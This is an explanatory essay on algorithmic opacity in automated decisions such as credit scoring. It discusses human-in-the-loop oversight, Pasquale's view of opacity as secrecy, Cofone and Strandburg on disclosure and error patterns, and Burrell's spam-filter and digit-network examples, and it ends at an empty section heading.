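# Algorithmic opacity and human control over automated decisions

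## How automated decisions are made and what makes them opaque

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or sort people so that an organisation can decide how to treat them. Lenders use them to grant credit, employers to screen job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and tax offices to pick cases for investigation. Algorithmic opacity means that a given person cannot tell how or why such a system reached its output. The organisation that chooses and runs the system (the operator) holds power over the people it decides about (the decision subjects), and people usually expect those with power over them to be able to give reasons. Opacity therefore concerns lawyers and political philosophers as well as computer scientists.

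Suppose a woman asks her bank for £8,000 to replace her car. The bank feeds her details into a scoring model that it bought from an outside vendor. The model gives her a score of 392, but the bank lends only at 400 or above. The loan officer sees the score and a red flag, and tells her that the system has declined her application. When she asks why, the officer does not know, and neither do the bank's managers, because the vendor gave them a report on the model's accuracy but not the formula.

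Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, discusses a hypothetical bank that refuses a credit card and will say only that "the system has decided", even where it could find out the reasons. Banks often do not know the reasons. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, while 34% said they had a complete one. Firms attributed this largely to models bought from third parties. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third-party systems made up 39% of all systems reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 53% of those that firms rated most material to their business.

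### How a score arises

The simplest scoring model is a weighted sum. Each fact about the applicant (a feature) has a weight, the program multiplies the two, and it adds up the results. With made-up weights, the applicant's 392 might come about like this:

| Feature | Her value | Points per unit | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | | | +500 |
| Annual income, in thousands of pounds | 32 | +2 | +64 |
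| Years in current job | 1 | +8 | +8 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | −40 | −80 |
| Percentage of her credit limit in use | 70 | −1 | −70 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 3 | −10 | −30 |
| **Score** | | | **392** |

Anyone with this table can tell her how changes to her record would affect her score. She would have scored 402 and got the loan with one fewer credit application, and exactly 400 with another year in her job. If one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name, her true score is 432 and she has grounds to complain.

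An expert could set those weights by hand. In machine learning, a program finds them from records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not. One common method, logistic regression, first turns the weighted sum *z* (suitably rescaled) into a probability of repayment:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes *p* for a past borrower, and compares it with what happened, written *y*: 1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not. It then nudges every weight:

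new weight = old weight + η × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

Here *x* is the borrower's value for that feature and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the model gave a borrower a 0.8 chance of repaying and the borrower defaulted. The error, *y* − *p*, is −0.8, so the program lowers the weight on recent credit applications, and lowers it three times as much if the borrower had made three applications instead of one. The program repeats this over thousands of records until further changes hardly improve the fit.

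Nobody now chooses the −40 for a missed payment. It is used because, together with the other weights, it fits the records well, which makes it harder to interpret than it looks. If people who have just changed jobs also tend to apply for more credit, the weights for those two features depend on each other, and neither measures its own feature alone. The records also cover only people who have received a loan. Still, there are only five weights, and the loan officer could write them on a card.

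Larger models lose this convenience, mainly because their features no longer act separately. A neural network is built from small units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Suppose the score above included one such unit, which takes the percentage of credit in use, subtracts 10 for each year in the job, subtracts a further 50, and treats any negative result as zero. For the applicant, that gives 70 − 10 − 50 = 10. If the unit's own weight is −3, she loses another 30 points. Had she been in the job for four years, the unit would have given zero and she would have lost no points from it. The number of points she loses for her credit use now depends on how long she has been in her job.

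One such unit is easy to describe, but a large network has many thousands of them, arranged in layers, with millions of weights between them. Each layer works on the outputs of the one before. Gradient boosting, the most common type of model in the 2024 survey at 32% of reported uses, becomes similarly complex by adding up a long series of small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the features), each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

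In both cases every number is stored in a file. Someone with that file and enough time could redo the whole calculation for the applicant, but would only get her score again, along with many intermediate numbers that don't correspond to anything a banker has a word for. The vendor may also retrain the model on new data next month, which would change those numbers.

### Opaque to whom

Whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it, as well as on the model itself. Even the five-weight model, which is simpler than the large one, is completely opaque to an applicant who has never seen the table.

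The standard definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly those that bear on knowing whether the result is sound. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, which run through far more steps than any human or group of humans could check.

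Taken literally, the definition sets a very high bar for transparency, since hardly anyone knows every relevant element of a car engine or a bank. Claus Beisbart (2021) instead proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree: a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems more useful for comparing two models. Humphreys's definition has the advantage of requiring us to specify who lacks the knowledge, and in the loan case there are at least five candidates.

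- The applicant does not know which facts the model used, what they weighed, or perhaps even that the cut-off was 400.
- The loan officer sees the score and the cut-off, and nothing behind them.
- The bank's managers know what they paid for and how accurate the vendor reported it to be. They may have set the cut-off themselves. They do not have the weights.
- The regulator may have the legal power to demand all of it, but has perhaps never asked, or has no staff who could read the answer.
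- The developer at the vendor has the code, the weights and the training records, and may still be unable to put into words why this applicant scored 392.

The obstacle for the applicant, the officer and the managers is largely that someone else has the information, or could get it, and withholds it. This is opacity from secrecy, and the vendor could end much of it by sending them the information. Müller calls it "shallow" and stresses that it is a matter of power. Nobody is hiding anything from the developer, who instead faces opacity from the model itself. This kind remains even for experts with full access when the learned calculation does not match human ways of reasoning. If the vendor's model is the five-weight table, there is almost none of this second kind and the whole problem is secrecy. An outsider who has seen only the refusal letter cannot tell whether the model itself is also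 opaque.

Philosophers disagree about how far opacity depends on the observer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations, whereas in most accounts since Humphreys it results from a lack of skill, poor practice or human nature.

### What the applicant is asking

Which elements are relevant depends on what a person wants to know. When the applicant asks "why?", she could want to know any of three things, which people often confuse.

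The applicant may want to know *why this output*, or what in her file produced 392 and not 400. With the table, the answer takes a minute. With a large model, firms use methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI had such a method, and 64% used Shapley additive explanations, which consider all possible combinations of features. These methods need a rule to split joint effects, such as the 30 points she lost through her credit use and her short time in the job together, so the results are informative but depend partly on the rule.

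An applicant may want to know *how the system works in general*: what inputs it takes, what the vendor trained it to predict, where the cut-off is, how often it is wrong and for whom. A regulator can learn most of this without looking at any individual applicant. The applicant could learn exactly why her own application was rejected and still not know how the model treats anyone else.

Or she may want to know *whether its use is justified*. Müller thinks this question usually lies behind the complaint, because someone who asks why a machine turned them down wants reasons that justify the decision as well as a causal explanation. "You lost 30 points for three recent credit applications" is a complete causal answer, but neither it nor complete knowledge of the formula would settle whether a bank should penalize people for shopping around for a cheap loan. Conversely, the bank might have good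 evidence, from thousands of later repayments, that the score predicts well and treats groups of applicants alike, even if no one there knows how it works. One of the main disputes in the field is whether such evidence is enough.

Müller also treats the demand for explanation as more modest than it can sound. The people who use a model, rather than the model itself, need to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The standard for those explanations rises with the stakes, and humans are not especially good at explaining their own decisions anyway.

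### In, on and out of the loop

Banks often reply that a person makes the decision, not the model. The terms for describing a person's role in automated decisions come largely from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it can select and attack targets while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts without human input.

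In the loan example, the officer is in the loop if no refusal can go out until they click "confirm". If refusals go out automatically while a supervisor watches a screen and can stop one, the supervisor is on the loop. If refusals go out without either check, nobody is in or on the loop. Some writers add a person *over* the loop, who, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This arrangement can handle many decisions, but the reviewer discovers harm to an individual only late.

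In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a clearer test, based on what happens if the human does nothing. If the process stops, the human is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it continues, the human is on the loop and acts as a switch. Some uses of these terms are loose by this test. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher's example of on-the-loop control is a tax system that issues recommendations and even court summonses by itself, which officials then choose whether to carry out. If nothing takes effect until an official acts, that official is a gate and therefore in the loop.

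However, the test establishes only a person's position in the decision process. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, and Baum and Laux state that position is not enough without the capacity, information and authority to use it. A loan officer assigned to check the model's outputs might have 200 files to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The officer sees a score without reasons, so has nothing specific to disagree with. If the bank requires a written defence of every override but none for agreeing, agreeing is the sensible choice. An officer who reads the score before the file may also never form a separate opinion. Under these conditions, the officer could sign every refusal without changing any of the model's decisions.

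This problem arose early in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their human supervision was so limited. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but warned against an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp". Danaher adds that even people in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system whose workings nobody can explain in human language.

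Operators also have an incentive to be vague about the human's role. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an operator may benefit from having a person somewhere in the process. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that exemptions of this kind encourage firms to describe a system as having a human in the loop without saying what the human does. Even a conscientious official may leave the applicant no better off. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) distinguishes an official's good judgement from the opportunity for the person being judged to understand and question the decision.

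People want the officer to have something closer to what philosophers call meaningful human control. This requires that outcomes respond to human reasons (the tracking condition) and that some person can fairly be held responsible for them (the tracing condition).

### The dispute

Four writers have shaped most of the debate about whether people can keep that kind of control over decisions they make with systems they cannot follow, and whether the technology or the operators are at fault when they lose it.

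Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, argues that opacity is mostly secrecy, which firms and agencies maintain because it serves their power. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, agrees that secrecy and a lack of technical training explain some of the opacity, but argues that some comes from machine learning itself and would remain even after full disclosure. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, denies that any system is beyond the understanding of experts with full access, and thinks that calling a system inscrutable excuses the people who built it and chose to use it. John Danaher, a philosopher of law, argues that as opaque systems spread through government, they take public decisions out of human control, which makes those decisions less legitimate even when the results are good.

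## Pasquale: opacity is mostly secrecy that serves those who keep it

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, asks who benefits when the public cannot tell how powerful firms operate. One of his first examples is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who wrote in 2011 that an "unredeemably opaque" invisible hand runs modern markets and that nobody, including regulators, gets more than a glimpse of its workings. If he is right, there is little point in regulators intervening. But financiers might be deliberately keeping regulators from understanding their business, in which case that ignorance is a reason to regulate them more.

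Pasquale thinks that in much of finance and the internet industry, opacity is secrecy that serves the companies that keep it. Borrowers know so little about credit scores because people arranged it that way, unlike human ignorance of the deep ocean, which nobody arranged. Laws on trade secrets, privacy and freedom of information largely determine what outsiders can find out about a company, and legislators can rewrite those laws.

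### The one-way mirror

Pasquale uses "black box" to mean both a flight recorder and a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Firms record what people buy, read and search for, but people cannot see what firms do with the recordings. He compares this to a one-way mirror, and he counts the ability to scrutinize others while avoiding scrutiny among the most important forms of power. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet the borrower never learns exactly how it was calculated. An analytics firm may label someone an "unreliable" worker and never tell her.

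The mirror matters more as software takes over decisions that people used to think through. Pasquale writes that authority is "increasingly expressed algorithmically". People still have to choose the rules, and some of those choices are value judgements. Whoever builds a restaurant recommender decides, if only by default, whether to factor in how restaurants treat their staff. The ranked list that diners see doesn't show that anyone made this choice.

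The stakes are higher in credit. *Interview on the Black Box Society* (Joseph and Pasquale, 2014) discusses a lender that charges 15% interest to people with a past default, because they often default again. The lender does not ask whether the borrower refused to pay, had a medical emergency in the family, or had been overcharged by an earlier, discriminatory lender. The high rate may then help cause the next default, which makes the score look right. Pasquale calls this "laundering" biased decisions into scores that seem objective. As long as the method is secret, no outsider can show that this is happening.

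### Three ways to keep the box shut

Pasquale lists three strategies for keeping information hidden. *Real secrecy* puts a barrier in front of the information, such as a locked door or an email password. *Legal secrecy* obliges those who know something to keep quiet about it, so a bank employee may not tell friends what is in a customer's account. *Obfuscation* is deliberate concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents.

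The first two examples are harmless, and few people would want to give up passwords or bank confidentiality. Pasquale objects to who gets to use these tools against whom. Data brokers collect intimate facts about millions of people, then cite trade secrecy when someone asks where the facts came from. The vendor in the loan example could use all three strategies. It keeps its formula on a protected server, its contract might forbid the bank from discussing the model, and it could respond to a regulator's demand for documents by sending every draft of the code since the company was founded.

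The result in each case is opacity, which Pasquale defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". In a note he contrasts it with mystery, which he reserves for things that nobody can ever know. His definition is narrower than the usual one, under which a system can be opaque to someone even if nobody could remedy that. It also settles part of the argument in advance, since incomprehensibility that nobody could remedy would not count as opacity.

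Pasquale also makes a factual claim, that most of what people cannot understand about these firms could be remedied. He says secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies. Outsiders cannot follow search rankings mainly because legal and technical barriers keep them out, though scale also plays a part. He gives complexity a larger role in finance, and grants that some of it results naturally from modern business, but says firms often contrive it for no good purpose. His evidence is a long series of cases from finance, search and the trade in personal data. They show convincingly that firms hide things when they benefit from doing so. But the cases are not a random sample, so how well they support his claim about most opacity depends on how typical they are.

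### Why disclosure fails

Pasquale favours much more openness but expects firms to defeat a rule that simply makes them publish everything, because they have defeated disclosure rules before. An investment prospectus can run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents, which refer to still others and sometimes contradict the first. Regulators have asked for plain language, and financiers have responded with more complicated transactions. In 2013, three years after the United States rewrote its banking law, a hedge fund manager told Frank Partnoy, a law professor, and Jesse Eisinger, a journalist, that no major financial institution's statements gave a meaningful clue about its risks.

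For Pasquale, transparency is only a step towards intelligibility. He wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency, and he even suggests that they should perhaps not allow transactions that firms cannot explain to outsiders. That suggestion is tentative and concerns finance. A scoring model differs from a tangle of contracts in at least one way, because its builders may have made it complex to improve its predictions. Pasquale also admits that his reforms would slow things down and that customers would probably bear some of the cost.

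None of this requires every borrower to understand the formula. Pasquale points out that most drivers don't understand their engines but can tell whether the car gets them where they are going. Nobody can judge a credit score that way, because when a bank wrongly turns down an applicant, she never gets the chance to repay the loan, and neither she nor the bank sees the mistake. He therefore wants independent reviewers to be able to understand important systems soon, and the public to get access to the record over the following years and decades. He also proposes public alternatives, such as public credit scores, whose owners would have less reason to hide anything.

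### His reply on machine learning

The book's critics called this naive about the technology. One reviewer, David Auerbach, wrote that even insiders cannot control the effects of their algorithms, and asked who has time to check hundreds of millions of classifications. Pasquale (2016), in *Bittersweet Mysteries of Machine Learning (A Provocation)*, answered that people should be suspicious when "too complex to understand" turns so easily into "too complex to regulate". He observed that the most extreme opponents of regulation put every stage out of reach by calling the data a trade secret, the processing incomprehensible and the output free speech.

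He had disputed the first and third claims elsewhere. Here he grants the second for the sake of argument and shows how much regulators could still do.

However complicated a credit model is, a person can read a list of the data sets that went into it, and Pasquale does not want health records on that list. Leaving them out has a limited benefit, because the model may still infer who is ill from what people buy. Pasquale concedes that such proxies can frustrate accountability.

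Regulators could also restrict where firms use these models. If a bank cannot give customers a narrative account of how it decided on their loans, the government could deny it some of the licences and privileges that banks depend on, or require it to use a public scoring model.

Finally, they could regulate the results. When someone asked the head of Affirm, a lending start-up, why it had made a particular loan, he said "I wouldn't know", because the mathematical model had approved the borrower. The firm's lawyer added that it wanted to avoid a tool that seemed neutral but did not have a neutral impact. Affirm was apparently concerned about effects on groups even though its chief executive could not explain that loan. Pasquale wants the law to entrench and extend the restrictions on such effects.

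His title refers to an abandoned line of American court opinions. Some judges had held that a government could grant a benefit (the sweet) on the condition that it could withdraw the benefit without explanation (the bitter). The Supreme Court rejected this in 1985. He thinks firms are proposing the same bargain when they offer instant decisions in return for freedom from regulation.

### Gaming and trade secrets

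Operators usually give two reasons for keeping a system secret. The first is that people who know the rule will game it by changing whatever it measures without becoming more deserving, and the rule will stop working. Pasquale accepts this reason in some cases, since nobody wants terrorists to know exactly what airport security looks for. The second is that if rivals can copy a model that a company has paid to develop, nobody will pay to develop the next one. New York City's school officials give both reasons for not telling parents how the admissions lottery works.

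The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give the fullest answer in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, where they argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only when four conditions hold. The rule must be a loose stand-in for what the operator cares about. The disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worth the effort or expense. The change must improve the score without making the person any more eligible.

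The five-weight loan model shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and few people will stay an extra year in a job for eight points. Paying off a credit card raises the score, but it also makes the borrower a better risk, so the bank should welcome it. The weak point is the percentage of the credit limit in use, because an applicant at 70% could ask the card company to double her limit. Her usage would fall to 35% and her score would rise by 35 points, although she owed as much as before. The bank could keep that one factor secret, or it could use a better measure of debt.

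This illustrates a more general point in their article, that a rule which is easy to game is usually a poor one. They imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can publish the requirement with little worry, because hardly anyone would fake that. If it requires only a single ten-hour stint, people will fake it, but plenty of uncommitted people would have passed anyway. There are exceptions, such as when police identify gang members by watching a hideout. The rule is accurate, but the gang can ruin it by moving, because its link to the building was incidental.

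Cofone and Strandburg note that trade secret law normally lets rivals reverse-engineer a product or invent it independently, so protection lasts roughly in proportion to how hard the innovation was to make. Neither route works well for decision systems. A rival cannot buy a credit model and take it apart, since its outputs are scattered among thousands of applicants, and only the lender knows who repaid. The secret may therefore last far longer than the investment warrants. When a government commissions a custom system, the contract already pays for the innovation. And if buyers cannot tell good models from bad ones, secrecy does not reward the better developer.

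Strandburg and Cofone do not dismiss either defence entirely. An off-the-shelf commercial model that is accurate for everyone arguably deserves some protection. But Strandburg told NYU Law that they had come to suspect that people sometimes used the gaming argument "as an excuse" to avoid debating the rest.

### What patterns of error reveal

Cofone and Strandburg use the principal-agent problem from economics to distinguish good reasons for secrecy from excuses. The problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot fully see what the agent does. The agent can then shirk, or work hardest on whatever the principal happens to notice. Cofone and Strandburg treat operators as agents and the public as the principal.

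That is plainly right for a government department. It is more contentious for a bank, which would say it works for its shareholders. They answer that laws on discrimination and consumer protection give private lenders duties to the public, but they leave open how far those duties extend. The argument probably holds even if one rejects the label, because it requires only the weaker premise that lenders have legal duties which outsiders cannot check and which cost money to fulfil.

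Operators should therefore publish what kinds of mistakes they make, and about whom. Suppose the bank in the loan example runs a trial in which it lends to every applicant, whatever their score, and waits to see who repays. A thousand applicants belong to group A, as do most of the bank's existing customers, and a thousand belong to group B. The bank then compares who repaid with what the model would have decided.

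| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who repaid | 800 | 800 |
| Applicants who defaulted | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongful refusals (would have repaid) | 40 | 120 |
| Undeserved approvals (defaulted) | 110 | 30 |
| All errors | 150 | 150 |
| All approvals | 870 | 710 |

The model is wrong about 15% of each group, so a regulator who checked only its accuracy would find nothing odd. But it would refuse 15% of the good borrowers in group B and 5% of those in group A, and it would approve 55% of A's defaulters and 15% of B's. Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern, in which the errors favor one group over the other, *disparate asymmetry* and consider it strong evidence of a problem in the design. The same pattern led many people to call COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, racially biased.

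They also look for other patterns. One group may get more errors than another. For example, a model with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong about 3% of group A and 35% of group B, if B makes up about 22% of applicants. Many errors of both kinds in every group suggest that the operator has bought a cheap, bad model. It may be fine for one kind of error to be more common than the other if the imbalance is the same for all groups, since most people would rather acquit ten guilty defendants than convict one innocent one, but the operator should have to explain why it chose that balance.

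In the table's case, disclosure would proceed in stages, roughly like this:

| When | What the bank discloses | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Approval rates and both error rates for each group, how it estimated them, and how well the training and test data represent applicants | Everyone |
| Because of the gap between A and B | Its justification for the gap, the sources of the data, and what the vendor trained the model to predict | Everyone |
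| If the justification is poor | The weights, the code and any features that people could game | A regulator or independent auditor, or a court that restricts who sees them |

Rival developers might also get more detail in the last stage, so that someone has the chance to build a better model. The bank could still object that applicants would game the weights, but this is not a strong objection, because the bank already tolerates 110 undeserved approvals in group A and disclosure might cause a few more.

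Cofone and Strandburg treat the gap only as a presumption that the operator can rebut. It has to be rebuttable because such gaps can arise without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a score sorts applicants into a strong band, where 90% repay, and a weak band, where 50% do, in both groups. The bank lends only to the strong band. If that band contains 800 of the 1,000 people in group A but only 400 of the 1,000 in group B, the bank refuses 12% of A's good borrowers (100 of 820) and 45% of B's (300 of 660), even though the score means the same thing for both groups. Perhaps better data would let the bank find the good borrowers in the weak band. Until the public saw the numbers, it could not have asked whether the bank ought to pay for that data.

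A more practical difficulty is that banks do not know which of the people they refused would have repaid. They can estimate this by reviewing a sample of cases in more depth or by using the vendor's test data, but an operator that estimates its own errors has an incentive to understate them. Approval rates are harder to manipulate, and in this example the difference between 87% and 71% would be enough to prompt questions.

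### When the operator does not know either

Pasquale's metaphor of a one-way mirror fits best when somebody behind the mirror can see through it. The head of Affirm apparently could not, and neither can the managers in the loan example. Nicole Dewandre, an adviser at the European Commission, had already objected to the metaphor for a related reason. In *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, she doubts that collecting data gives firms anything like a spy's complete knowledge, and thinks the mirror wrongly suggests that transparency is the cure. She also worries that relying on watchdogs leaves citizens with the exhausting job of monitoring firms that ought to behave properly without being watched.

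Often, though, the operator is ignorant because a supplier keeps the information secret, as the bank's vendor does. The bank's managers signed the contract anyway, and not knowing can be convenient, because a manager who has never seen error rates by group cannot have ignored them. Cofone and Strandburg would remove that advantage by treating the failure to produce an error profile as a warning in itself, and they suggest that policymakers might ban a system whose operator has none. They add that some designers may choose a model nobody can read when a readable one would do nearly as well. Such ignorance serves the operator much as secrecy does, and Pasquale's argument extends to it fairly easily.

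The case is harder when a developer has full access and still cannot say why the applicant scored 392, which is why Burrell objects that opening the code may not be enough. Pasquale's definition counts this as opacity only if somebody could remedy it. His three measures from 2016 would still apply, and they would detect forbidden data and unequal results, but the applicant could not learn from them whether the model had made a mistake about her. For that problem, Pasquale has only his stronger rule, that a bank that cannot explain its decisions should lose some of its privileges. Whether that rule is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy would be lost.

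### Reasons that a person has thought about

Pasquale's later work is more about explanation than secrecy. In a 2017 article cited by Cox (2026), Pasquale argued that accountability requires people to be able to trace robots and algorithmic agents to their creators. *Data Access and AI Explainability* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the harm people suffer when they cannot access their own data or learn how others use it, and the contested legal rights meant to help them.

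Language models have since created a problem that his 2015 definition did not anticipate. An operator can now give everyone a fluent explanation, in plain English, that no human has thought about. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use such a model in disputes over unemployment benefits. The model drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence, which the department hopes will cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs it. If the referee disagrees, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy, which gives referees a fairly good reason to agree with the model.

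Pasquale thinks the referee has to do the reasoning, not just check the draft for errors. He objects to comparing the model to a law clerk who writes memos for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a model only predicts words. He adds that the comparison may not matter, because the law in some places requires the decision-maker's own thought. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had relied on a summary of submissions about a sacred site, and a judge held that he had to "apply his own mind" to the submissions themselves. This legal argument is the stronger one, since it would hold however capable models became.

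He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a fishing licence or a camera that films a car running a red light, provided people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. He also concedes that it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official really thought about a case.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes the reasons that actually moved a decision-maker from the reasons that count in favour of the decision, and argues that the second kind alone can make a model trustworthy. Cox likewise gives a new ground for doubting arguments that human deciders are preferable because they can explain themselves.

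Pasquale's requirement also suits some decisions better than others. The Nevada referee can read the transcript, ignore the draft and reach a conclusion by ordinary legal reasoning. A loan officer can read the applicant's file in the same way, but if the model predicts better because it has found patterns no officer would notice, an officer who reasons independently cannot use those patterns.

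## Burrell: some opacity remains when the code is open

Pasquale's remedies depend on someone being able to inspect the black box. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) asks how much that person would learn. She identifies three forms of opacity in systems such as credit scores, fraud detectors and spam filters. Only one of them ends when the owner discloses the code.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. The remedy is disclosure, by law if necessary, to the public or to an auditor who keeps the code confidential.

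Another source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. If the vendor in the loan example emailed its source code to the applicant, the code would no longer be secret from her, but she probably still wouldn't understand it. The remedy is to educate both the public and people such as journalists who could examine systems on the public's behalf. Programmers can also help by writing code that is easy to read. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that neither secrecy nor the need for expertise is unique to algorithms.

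The last form of opacity affects even a skilled programmer who has every file. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality", which means fitting a model to very many features at once, and the way humans reason and interpret. Disclosure and education don't remove it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about medical systems, calls it "cognitive mismatch" and describes it more strongly than Burrell does, as reasoning that nobody can explain in terms humans can understand.

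Her evidence is two small programs, one that reads handwritten digits and one that filters spam. Nothing about them is secret and a competent programmer can read all of the code, so any remaining opacity must be of the last kind.

### A network that reads digits

The digit reader is a small neural network whose input is the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its hidden units, so called because they sit between the input and the output, feed an output layer that scores each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

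Each hidden unit has one weight for every pixel, so anyone can print its weights as a picture that shows which parts of the image raise or lower its value. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 0 would probably mention a horizontal bar and a closed oval, and might expect one unit for bars and another for ovals. Burrell's pictures show irregular patches that match no stroke a person would name. The network can still recognize digits, because training adjusts the weights to reduce errors and does not specifically favor units that match nameable strokes.

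Training the network again gives different weights because the program starts from random values. Some differences are trivial, since two networks with the same hidden units in a different order would give the same answer for every image. But training can also produce units that divide up the work differently. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare this sensitivity to that of a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny change in starting position can change where the ball ends up. They distinguish *prediction opacity*, not knowing which real-world patterns a finished model encodes, from *learning opacity*, not understanding how training produced it. They argue that learning opacity comes from properties researchers can't remove without changing how networks learn, so some of it may be irreducible.

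Learning opacity probably matters less to someone subject to a decision, since an engineer can test a finished network without knowing how training produced it. It would matter to the loan applicant if two equally accurate models from different training runs scored her at 392 and 405, because her refusal would then depend on a random number as well as on her file. Burrell's second run shows that the weights change, but not that the decisions do.

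The pictures are good evidence that a network can succeed without using human concepts, but weaker evidence that people can't understand it. They show a single layer of one small network, and interpretability researchers have since found parts they can understand in much larger ones. But according to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a person can learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit contributes, and still find those features "inscrutable or gerrymandered".

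### A filter with 1,899 weights

The spam filter is the more interesting case because it is much simpler. *Programming Exercise 6*, a handout from the machine learning course it comes from, explains how to build it.

The program first converts each email to lower case, removes formatting tags, replaces every web address with the same placeholder, and cuts words down to their stems, so that "discounts" and "discounted" both become "discount". Then, for each of 1,899 common words, it records a 1 if the email contains the word and a 0 if it does not. This discards the order of the words and how often each one appears, so using "please" ten times produces the same record as using it once.

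The model is a linear support vector machine. From 4,000 emails already marked as spam or not, the training program finds one weight per word, plus a constant, that separate the two kinds of email with as wide a margin as it can manage while tolerating some mistakes. To classify a new email, the filter computes

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₈₉₉*x*₁₈₉₉

where each *x* is the 1 or 0 for a word, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is the constant. If the score is zero or more, the email is spam. On 1,000 emails kept back for testing, the filter is right about 98.5% of the time, so it makes roughly 15 mistakes.

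Burrell tries a spam filter on the "Nigerian" scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune to anyone who will help to move it. A person recognizes this type of fraud partly from the mention of Nigeria. In the filter, "Nigeria" has a weight of about −0.002, so its presence makes an email look very slightly *less* like spam. The largest weight, about 0.50, is for the word "our".

The sum for such an email might look like this. The weights for "our" and "Nigeria" are the real ones, and the other numbers are made up.

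| In the email | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| "our" | +0.50 |
| "dollar" | +0.30 |
| "please" | +0.25 |
| "Nigeria" | −0.002 |
| All its other listed words together | −0.20 |
| Constant | −0.45 |
| **Score** | **+0.398** |

The filter blocks this email. It still does if the scammer deletes only "Nigeria" (which changes the score to 0.400), only "dollar" (0.098) or only "please" (0.148). If the scammer deletes both "dollar" and "please", the score falls to −0.152 and the email goes through. Burrell got the same result with her scam email, which passed once she had removed the mentions of money and "please", although a human reader would still have recognized the fraud.

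The example also shows why it can be hard to give a single reason for an output, even with a model this simple. The email is still blocked if only "dollar" or only "please" is removed, but it gets through if both are.

### The trouble with a list of top words

The handout suggests that students inspect the filter by printing the 15 words with the largest positive weights. In order, they are "our", "click", "remov", "guarante", "visit", "basenumb", "dollar", "will", "price", "pleas", "nbsp", "most", "lo", "ga" and "dollarnumb". Someone skimming this list will notice "click", "guarantee", "dollar" and "price", and may conclude that the filter has captured what makes an email spam.

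The list isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it leaves out 1,884 words whose small weights can add up. If an email contains 60 of them with an average weight of −0.01, they contribute −0.60, which more than cancels out "our". The list also shows only the words that count towards spam. A spammer would be more interested in the words that count against it, which they could paste at the bottom of the message.

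Several entries are not words. "Nbsp" is the code for a kind of space in web pages, and presumably survives because the cleaning step removes formatting tags but not this code. Its weight therefore reflects the email's formatting. Burrell takes "basenumb" to stand for any number, but the handout's rules turn a plain number into "number" and "EC2" (the name of an Amazon service) into "ecnumb". So "basenumb" is more likely to be "base" followed by digits, as in base64, a common way of encoding email attachments. If so, a careful reader with full access misread the sixth-largest weight in the filter, and the mistake is easy to correct only because the cleaning rules are public too.

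### Unreadable or just strange

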